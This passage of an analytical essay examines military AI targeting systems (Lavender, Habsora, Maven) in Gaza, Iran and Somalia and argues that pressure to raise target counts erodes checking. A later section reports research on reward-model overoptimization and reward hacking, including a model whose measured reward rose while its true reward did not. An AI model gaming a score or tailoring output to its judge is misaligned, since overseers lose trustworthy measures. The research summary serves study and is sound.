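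No public document settles the matter. The military has not published the thresholds it used, the sample, or the share of marked people whom analysts rejected. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Several witnesses and two newspapers support the account of scores and hurried checks, but the account of the lowered threshold, which matters most for judging the effect of pressure on the software's output, still depends on B.

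### Whether the error rate was acceptable

Some of the sources defended the system. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had lost people on 7 October too, and thought that the machine "did it coldly". Another source argued that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the software's margin of error, including civilian deaths.

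B.'s argument depends on how Lavender's precision compares with that of human analysts under the same pressure, and nobody has published that comparison. If angry, exhausted analysts would have been right 70% of the time, using software that was right 90% of the time would have spared many people. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit of a different tool, a language-processing program, found it less accurate than a human officer would have been.

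The argument also gets weaker as the threshold falls. The first 20,000 people in the invented example include nine militants for every error, so using the list could make military sense even if each mistake did several times as much harm as a correct identification did good. The 17,000 people added later include only 1.5 militants for every error. Someone could reasonably defend the original list and reject the longer one.

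Precision also does not measure two sources of harm. Officers did not always check in real time that the marked man was at home. Before a November 2023 strike on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, the military had last checked his location seven hours earlier. The strike killed two women and missed him. Civilians also died when the identification was correct. Two sources told +972 Magazine that the military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and Kingsley reported an order that set the figure at 20 from the first day.

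### What the strikes on junior militants achieved

Killing enough Hamas fighters could serve Israel's aim of dismantling the group's military capabilities. But the officers' choices suggest they placed little value on each junior militant. Three sources said the military attacked these men only with unguided bombs, which are cheaper and less accurate, because it did not want to spend expensive ones on unimportant people. One officer called them "garbage targets", although he found them more ethical than the high-rise blocks that the military destroyed for deterrence. B. thought the killings made Israel safer in the short term. He thought they made it less safe in the long term, because nearly every family in Gaza had lost someone and Hamas would find it easier to recruit.

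The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E., an intelligence officer, said it was only a week or two. If so, it ended around the time the military approved wider use of Lavender, and the lower thresholds could not have affected many strikes. Another source said that a few weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the tracking software came to include everyone Lavender had marked. On 5 November the military began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat to its troops.

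E. said that the military stopped mainly to save bombs, because it feared a second war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The sources also mentioned American pressure and said the address databases had become much less useful because most homes had been destroyed and their residents had fled.

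## Maven and the American strikes on Iran

Habsora and Lavender only suggest what or whom to attack. The Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting platform, also helps staff choose an aircraft or missile and send the order. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

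Maven's supporters describe the platform by the number of targets a force can handle in a day, which they say has risen from under 100 to 5,000. They don't all use the 5,000 figure to mean the same thing, and the average daily total in Iran was a small fraction of it.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes Project Maven from the Maven Smart System. The project includes computer-vision models, which label objects in images. The Maven Smart System (Maven, for short) is Palantir's software, which displays those labels on a map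 with other intelligence.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an attack goes through these steps:

1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it 179 sources.
2. A computer-vision model finds a possible target and draws a yellow box around it. Analysts are responsible for checking the label.
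3. A user selects the object, and Maven lists the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one, sends the order, and watches the result through the same feeds.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had once required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 report by the audit office of the US Congress, calls such copying "swivel chair" work. Much of Maven's advantage therefore comes from removing clerical work, which need not make anyone's judgment worse.

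Palantir later added large language models, which let staff ask the system questions in plain English. According to a former technology chief of the project, the models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. The system was using Anthropic's Claude when the Iran war began. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use.

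Much of what is publicly known about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book on it in 2026. She told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that people used to act at six points in the cycle that leads to a strike. When she reported on it in 2023 and 2024, software was replacing them at three of those points and leaving them to supervise at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision.

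These demonstrations start with an object the software has detected, whereas the procedure the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe starts with an objective, and analysts work down from it to the sites that matter. Maven can support this planning too, but its advertised speed is mostly in the steps between detection and strike.

### Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000

The best-known figures come from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images and oversaw Maven's computer vision. According to an extract from Manson's book, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the officials said computer vision raised the number of targets American forces hit each day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models then raised it to 5,000.

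GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) also draws on Manson, but gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could process. CSIS, citing an anonymous NGA official, reports a tenfold increase in targeting speed followed by a fivefold one. These are probably three versions of the same claim.

The version of the claim that uses "hitting" is the least plausible. American aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties a day in the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel, with a much smaller air force, struck about 155 targets a day in Gaza in 2008, so "under 100" cannot have been the most that the whole American military could strike in a day before Maven. It more likely describes how many targets one headquarters could process in a day. In that case, 5,000 is closer to a count of nominated targets, and does not show how many a commander would approve.

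Officials and Palantir have given several other figures. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave one in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed in *The AI War on Iran*.

| Claim | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | NGA officials, in Hvylya | Targets "hit", but more likely targets processed |
| Detection nearly five times faster, with billions of detections | The NGA's former head, in Hvylya | Objects that software labelled in images |
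| Twice as many targets as in the 2003 Iraq war, planned by one person in two weeks | Palantir, in Democracy Now! | Planning work |
| About 20 staff matching a cell that had more than 2,000 | An assessment of army exercises, in CSIS | Staff needed for a similar performance |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours in Iran | The US military | Targets struck |

Only the last row counts strikes, and none of the rows counts what the strikes achieved.

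Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. This suggests a limit on how much faster a targeting cell could work without cutting analysis. If a target used to take 100 minutes, three of those went to analysis. A cell that handles ten times as many targets with the same staff has ten minutes for each, which leaves seven for collecting data if analysis still takes three. At fifty times as many targets, equivalent to a rise from 100 to 5,000, it has two minutes for each. Analysts would then have to cut their analysis by a third even if collecting data took no time.

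Cukor's percentages were a rough estimate, and a cell could avoid the cut by hiring more analysts or letting a language model do part of their work. But careful checking is compatible with the tenfold claim and not with the fiftyfold one. Manson describes an artillery soldier who found himself clicking "accept" on one suggestion after another, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

Palantir's claim is harder to interpret. Sankar said that planning the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved about 1,000 targets and took 50 to 100 people six months, or 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks. In the war on Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. These figures imply that the labour per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. Sankar put the gain at a factor of 50, and described it as an advantage over the adversary rather than over earlier American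 planners.

If that one person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days, each target got about five minutes. That is too little time to study an oil refinery's reserves, repair times and customers. The claim makes more sense if other people had already documented the sites, and the planner only matched them with weapons and put them in order. Sankar was also speaking for the company that sells the software.

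The army exercises are better evidence because they compare the number of staff needed for similar performance. In 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the unit that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That unit was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. However, the exercises involved no real enemy hiding from the sensors and no civilians who could be killed by mistake.

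### The strikes on Iran

The Trump administration said that American forces had struck 11,000 targets by 31 March, the 32nd day of the war. Manson told Hendrix in early April that Central Command's figure had passed 12,000.

| Period | Targets struck | Per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 32 days | About 10,000 | About 320 |
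| First 32 days together | 11,000 | About 340 |

The total then rose by only about 1,000 in roughly a week, so the pace had probably fallen again, although both totals are rounded. At 5,000 strikes a day, American forces would have passed 11,000 on the third day of the war. Israel averaged 429 targets a day during its first 35 days in Gaza, which is far smaller than Iran.

The number of targets that software could process was therefore probably not what limited the campaign after the first day. In simplified form, the limit works like this:

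strikes a day = the smaller of (approved targets ready to strike, strikes that aircraft and weapons can deliver)

Suppose staff have 5,000 approved targets ready and the available aircraft and missiles can hit 400 a day. If software doubles the list to 10,000, they can still hit only 400 a day. The extra targets can help only by giving commanders better ones to choose from, which depends on how well staff rank them.

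The Pentagon did run into a limit on weapons. Stanley said in September 2026 that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's system could find targets and pair them with weapons within minutes, but the department lacked a good way to plan for how many weapons would be left three months later.

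Manson said on Democracy Now! that the 1,000 targets of the first day were "not exclusively down to AI". A force that chooses when to start a war can prepare its first day's targets in advance, as Israel did with its target bank. CSIS still describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, a comparison that assumes the old limit was about 100 targets a day.

The strike totals are measures of performance. In early April Manson told Hendrix that the United States had "not yet achieved what they themselves set out to achieve", despite striking a huge number of targets. She cited former Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, who had recently said that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. This was a reporter's judgment after about six weeks of war, and some objectives take longer than that. But commanders could not tell from the count whether they were getting closer.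 As with the fall in enemy deaths in Vietnam, a fall in the daily rate had more than one possible explanation. It could mean that Iran had fewer valuable sites left, that the United States was saving missiles, or that crews were having more trouble finding the remaining targets.

The Pentagon committed itself to Maven before the war's outcome was known. On 9 March, the tenth day of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a "program of record", which would give it a regular place in the budget. The department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for the 2027 financial year. By September every American combatant command was using Maven, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, troop readiness and budgeting.

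Feinberg justified the decision by citing Maven's importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for sharing battlefield data across all its forces. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework for tracking progress towards the plan's goals, and recommended that it create one. Officials could say how many targets they expected to handle in a day before they had agreed how to measure progress on the wider plan.

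### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Democracy Now! put the toll at over 170.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside their compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target file that still showed the school as part of the compound would therefore have been about ten years out of date.

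If the cause at Minab was an outdated file, the error would resemble the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the CIA relied on a map that did not show the embassy's new site. Old records can mislead planners with or without Maven. The software could make such an error more likely if it displayed an old record with a label that looked current, or if staff trusted a site more because it appeared on the same screen as live data. It could also make one less likely by showing a recent satellite image next to the file.

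Democracy Now! reported that at the end of March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played any part in the strike, but it did not report a finding. American forces were using Maven on the day of the strike, but that does not establish that the system nominated the school as a target.

The number of first-day targets may matter more than the software. Checking 1,000 targets for one extra hour each would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 people. That is little work for a military preparing a war, and the school was not going to move during the check. Brigadier General John Cogbill, a deputy director of operations at Central Command, has said that shortening "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, is "universally good". He is right about a missile launcher that will drive away in 20 minutes, but speed has almost no benefit when the target is a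 building that has stood in the same place for over a decade.

Officials and journalists have linked Maven to civilian harm more directly in two earlier cases:

- **Iraq, 2024.** Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that computer vision had helped identify the targets of a set of American strikes. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.
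- **Syria, 2019.** During the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected his account.

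The software did not decide to attack in either case. At Barisha it detected a vehicle, perhaps correctly, and people then had to decide whether the men inside were enemies. A model that detects vehicles perfectly would have made the same contribution.

### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Minab is a single case, and the closest thing to a statistical test of Maven comes from Somalia, where the United States has fought al-Shabaab, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda, for well over a decade. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

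| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

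The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). Chance alone could explain this difference of six percentage points, because with so few strikes the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be explained by chance.

But the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. Under President Barack Obama, American forces in Somalia generally needed near certainty that the intended person was present and that no civilian would be harmed. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", which lifted that requirement there, The Intercept (2019) reported. A retired brigadier general told the outlet that the burden of proof had "changed dramatically". The designation also gave commanders more freedom to order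 strikes and raids, according to The War Horse, an American outlet that covers the military. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* says that reported strikes then rose dramatically, months before Maven reached the country. Shabibi also points out that the administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and that the military came to rely more on private contractors.

The new rules alone could account for the increase, without any effect from Maven. The two years after Maven's arrival had 153 strikes, or 6.4 a month. If the looser rules produced that rate from April 2017, the last eight months of the "before" period would have had about 51 strikes. That leaves 13 for the 16 months under the old rules, or slightly fewer than one a month, which is plausible for a campaign under strict rules. Airwars' two totals are also compatible with Maven having had a real effect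 on the number of strikes, and only month-by-month counts could separate the two explanations.

Manson's findings about the software make a large early effect unlikely. The first models at Baledogle, the Somali airbase where American special forces worked, assessed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off. They also marked nearly everything. The analysts soon stopped using them and resumed only after Project Maven sent someone to work beside them and adjust the display. The breakthrough came when a model spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson told Hendrix that the technology was still "extremely shonky" for years afterwards. According to her book, the first generation of models was less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, though these figures may not apply to Somalia. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi,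 2026), the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali footage.

Poor software can still do harm if people trust it, and a Maven failure in Somalia could have killed Somalis. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven into military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson told Hendrix that the project's leaders chose the country partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

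Shabibi says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes Maven's role in the increase nearly impossible to establish, and he doesn't claim that Maven caused it. He concludes only that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, although deaths might have risen even further under the new rules without Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told him that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

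Later strikes in Somalia are better evidence of the effect of rules, because Maven was available throughout. The United States launched 48 strikes there during Joe Biden's four years as president and at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). If Maven alone increased the number of strikes, it should have done so under Biden too, when the software was better than in 2017.

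In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more authority to order strikes, and attacks on lower-level fighters became standard practice. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman for US Africa Command confirmed that this coincided with the rise in strikes in Somalia. Israel had similarly widened its list of permitted targets in 2023, when it began to attack junior militants in their homes. But part of the increase in Somalia came from US support for one offensive, by troops from the northern region of Puntland against the local branch of the Islamic State. At least 77 of the 132 strikes in 2025 targeted that branch.

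That offensive took ground from the Islamic State, but over the same period al-Shabaab took back much of the territory it had lost in 2022 and 2023, despite more strikes against it. Long War Journal links its recovery partly to political conflict within the Somali government, which air strikes could not resolve.

Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in the spring of 2025, so outsiders can no longer follow civilian deaths in Somalia through official figures. It still publishes the number of strikes, and DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, used the command's count up to the end of November.

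### The case for volume

Supporters of high-volume targeting are mostly thinking of a war with Russia or China. Hart (2025) makes their argument in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, he writes, NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day against a relatively weak state. He attributes this to shortages of aircraft and trained targeting staff, slow data systems, and the legal and political limits each ally set. A NATO officer who served in the campaign complained to him of "Post-it note" methods. Hart thinks a war with a major power would require hundreds of targets a day, and wants NATO to increase its capacity more than tenfold without adding staff.

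The volume of strikes can decide whether a campaign works at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that an invading army has 3,000 guns and rocket launchers and can repair or replace 30 a day, and that half of all strikes destroy their targets.

| Strikes a day | Destroyed | Replaced | Change in the enemy's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 30 | Grows by 17.5 a day |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | Grows by 5 a day |
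| 60 | 30 | 30 | No change |
| 300 | 150 | 30 | Falls by 120 a day, to zero in 25 days |

Increasing the number of strikes from 25 to 50 has no lasting effect, but increasing it from 60 to 300 wins the artillery battle. This is the same arithmetic as the crossover point in Vietnam, but its assumptions fit a large conventional war better. A rocket launcher is easier to identify than a guerrilla, and destroying it directly reduces the fire on one's own troops. There are also thousands of worthwhile targets, compared with ten in the hypothetical targeting cell. A commander who counts destroyed launchers is still using a measure of performance, but that count is much closer to his objective than the body count was in Vietnam.

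A large number of targets also allows simultaneous attacks. An enemy can reroute supplies around one broken bridge but not around 20 that are destroyed on the same night. General Clark's long target list in Kosovo had the same justification.

Some targets also disappear quickly. In one case that Manson describes, the United States gave Ukraine the location of what it believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. Hart argues that the fastest exchanges, such as those with enemy artillery, will require responses faster than humans can decide, with limited or sometimes no direct human involvement. He would keep strategic targets under tight central control, especially those where a strike could provoke a nuclear response. The RUSI researchers' warning about uncoordinated targeting applies to the exchanges he would delegate.

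Hart spent more than 30 years as an intelligence officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, so he knows the procedure well. He now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and his proposal relies on large amounts of it. That is a reason to look for independent support for his claim that technology could raise capacity tenfold and make strikes more accurate, though it doesn't make his figures for Libya wrong.

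Faster targeting also requires enough weapons to strike the targets. Three hundred strikes a day is 9,000 a month, and the war with Iran exposed weak planning for munitions at a similar rate. Cheap drones could carry out some of those strikes, but only against targets within range.

People who worked on Maven also told Manson that an algorithm's mistake at sea would hit water, whereas one in a city would hit civilians. The Pentagon has trained models to recognise Chinese warships for a possible war over Taiwan, and even that simpler task has proved difficult, because spray on a drone boat's camera could make the software lose track of a ship. Most of the targets in Hart's war would be in populated parts of Europe, including the Baltic region.

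The oldest objection to the case for volume is that the enemy will adapt. Manson cites Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who examined mass-produced weapons in a treatise published in English in 1899. Bloch expected longer wars and stalemate because both sides would have the weapons, while others had hoped that faster killing would shorten or prevent wars.

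## Whether automation makes the effect stronger

Armed forces distorted their counts long before any had software that proposes targets. Automation makes the effect stronger only if the same pressure from a commander now leads to less truthful reports, weaker evidence or less worthwhile targets than it used to.

| Case | The count | Who wanted more | Who checked | What gave way | Objective served? |
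|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, ground war | Enemy dead | Headquarters and division commanders | Mostly the units that did the killing | Truth of reports, and care over whom troops killed | No |
| Vietnam and Laos, air war | Sorties, then trucks | Competing services and the Seventh Air Force | Aircrews, with occasional photographs and reviews | Truth of reports; value of each sortie | Little lasting effect on supplies |
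| Kosovo | Target files, then vehicles | General Clark | Allied governments before strikes, a NATO team after the war | Value of targets | Yes, but how much the longer list helped is disputed |
| Colombia | Combat kills | Commanders and the defence ministry | Almost nobody until the press and prosecutors did | Truth of reports, through murder | No sign that the rewards helped |
| Ukraine | Hits on video | Defence ministry | Officials outside the unit | Little public evidence of a loss | Undecided |
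| Gaza, Habsora | Targets found and struck | Senior officers and, reportedly, the prime minister | Analysts, then commanders | Evidence per target and value of targets, on anonymous testimony that the military disputes | Uncertain |
| Gaza, Lavender | People marked and proposed | Superiors, according to officers | Officers, for anything from seconds to hours | Evidence per person, on similar testimony | Uncertain |
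| Iran, Maven | Targets processed and struck | Pentagon officials, who presented higher capacity as progress | Analysts and commanders, with no published results | Unknown | Not by early April 2026 |

Pressure to raise a count seems to lower the quality of whatever work people control and nobody else checks. Soldiers in the Mekong Delta and in Colombia controlled the reports of kills, so the reports became false. Clark's planners needed approval for every file, so they chose sites that nobody would object to. Officers who worked with Lavender say they could decide how long to look at a file and how low a score to accept. If this pattern is right, software moves the loss of quality from the report after an attack to the evidence before it.

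The table cannot show whether the loss also grew, because the wars had different enemies and rules. Governments also loosened the rules for strikes in both Gaza and Somalia at about the time their forces began to rely on the software. The claim that automation makes the effect stronger therefore rests on how software changes a staff's work, and on experiments.

### Cheap nominations and scarce reviewers

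In the hypothetical targeting cell, the shortage of analysts' hours limited how far a commander could push for more files. A program that scores every resident of a city loosens that limit because, once running, it can produce another thousand names with almost no extra work.

The time it took to document a target also kept unimportant ones off the list. An analyst who needs eight hours to document a target will spend them on a headquarters rather than a junior guard's flat. If software and a 20-second check replace the eight hours, the time falls by a factor of 1,440, and a target a thousandth as valuable as the headquarters becomes worth the effort of listing. But automation doesn't reduce the price of a bomb or the number of people in the flat, so the list can fill up with targets that aren't worth striking.

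Inflating the body count required many soldiers to cooperate, and some commanders, such as General Weyand, refused to take part. With an automated system, one officer can lower the threshold for every name in a database in a moment, and nobody has to file a false report. B., the Lavender officer, described such a change on days when targets ran short. People who receive the longer list may not know that the threshold has changed.

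The time of the people who check is still scarce. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations a day and each reviewer works eight hours.

| Time per nomination | Hours for 1,000 nominations | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | About 6 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | About 62 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 625 |

At 20 seconds per nomination, one officer could review a list of 1,000 before the end of a shift. At 30 minutes each, the same list would take about 62 people, and 5,000 nominations, the daily capacity that officials claim for Maven, would take more than 300. Ten reviewers have 80 hours a day between them, or just under five minutes for each of the 1,000 nominations. If they spent half an hour on each, they would finish 160 and leave 840 in a queue. The commander can then press the staff about the length of the queue too, and the quickest way to shorten it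 is to spend less time on each file.

This shortage isn't inevitable. On 12-hour shifts, the 300 or so soldiers at the Israeli targets centre would have had 3,600 hours a day, about seven times what half-hour reviews of 1,000 nominations require. Many of them must have had other work, but a military that can staff such a centre can probably staff a proper review. Checks in Gaza reportedly lasted under a minute, and RUSI suggests this was due to a mix of fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Commanders could have reduced the fatigue and pressure by asking for fewer targets.

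Some advocates judge the software itself by speed. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer who now advises the defence industry, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that time is "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. He also wants commanders to keep the final decision on lethal force. But time is a measure of performance, and a program can do well on it by shortening the part of the work that catches errors.

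### The case against blaming software

The worst falsification in the table, in Colombia and the Mekong Delta, happened without automated targeting. Software can't be rewarded with leave or promotion for a false report, but the people who run it might be.

People can also do harm by ignoring software when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

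Software can also leave better records than a wartime staff does. The economists who studied Colombia's brigades and Vietnam's hamlet scores had to reconstruct basic facts from whatever records had survived. A system that logged every score, every change of threshold and the time an officer spent on each file would preserve such facts. These records help only if somebody outside the staff can read them, and Israel has not published Lavender's thresholds. Reading them may not be enough either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that people can read every word of the instructions that steer a language model and still struggle to predict the effect of a small change.

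Another argument is that staff could spend the time they save on checking. Suppose that a careful file takes six hours of gathering data and two of checking it, and that software takes over the gathering. The cell's 40 hours could then give five files eight hours of checking each, four times as much as before. They could also give 20 files two hours each, as before, or 40 files one hour each. A commander who praises the daily total will probably get 40 files. On this argument, software lets the cell produce more of whatever the commander rewards, including careful checking.

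How much automation strengthens the effect depends on the kind of software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and that people debating these systems should name the one they mean. Automation most plausibly strengthens the effect when a program scores people, because officers can widen the category of "militant". They have less room to widen the category when a program detects tanks in images, though they can still lower its detection threshold.

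A generator could rank its suggestions by how much each would contribute to the campaign objective, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of sites. For example, analysts could ask for the 20 depots whose loss would most slow an armoured division. This may be the best use of automation in targeting, but it requires a score for "contribution", and that score, like a target count, can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure.

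### Searching hard for a high score

Machine-learning researchers have studied what happens when a program searches ever harder for high scores on an imperfect measure. Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then favour the answers it scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of pushing this further. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, had a language model write n answers to each question, and kept the answer that the smaller model scored highest. The true score of the chosen answers followed the formula

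R = d × (α − β × d)

where d grows with n and measures how far the chosen answers have moved from ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each small model. The true score rises until d reaches α ÷ 2β and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. Because d grows slowly, that sixtyfold increase raised it only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Training the small model on more data weakened the effect.

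Later papers disagree about how common the fall is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that pick high-scoring answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were still better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing computer code. In the worst of them, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs gave a correct one about 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The two findings may be compatible, since a fall can appear only in searches larger than a test covers. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a small search to a larger one.

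The result supports the case for using software to rank targets, but it also shows how errors can go unnoticed. When a program keeps the best of 64 answers, nearly half of its choices come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% would barely change the program's average accuracy, yet it would affect nearly half of what the program selects.

Checking the candidates before ranking them does not remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses programs that filter out unsafe answers and then choose the highest-scored remaining one. Suppose one candidate in 100 is an unsafe answer that gets past the filter and outscores every safe one. The program will pick an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time from 100 candidates and 99% of the time from 500. A targeting staff could make the same mistake with a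 clinic that an old record lists as a command post. The clinic would pass a check against that record and rank near the top because command posts are important targets.

A score can also rise because the work has been fitted to the judge. Wahi reports that revised instructions raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. This is a single author's report of his own earlier result. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's measured reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while its true reward stayed near zero. An analyst whose files must satisfy a checklist could likewise learn which phrases get them approved.

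Better feedback lets a program search harder before its results get worse, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The best true gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each extra batch helped less.

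The nearest equivalent to these comparisons in targeting is a damage assessment that shows whether the software was right. RUSI cites a claim by +972 Magazine that the Israeli military abolished such assessments for junior militants. RUSI also saw no sign that the military was using the results of strikes to correct its software. If the military was not doing so, the software could search through more people every week without getting better at choosing among them.

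### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to a machine's advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point to take part, and 236 did, for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger, all with some university education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

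Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

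In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Across all advisers, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the difference in testing had little effect on the public.

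Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as reluctance to trust a good system. That figure is doubtful. They describe their sample as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number one would expect for all the easier rounds with an AI adviser:

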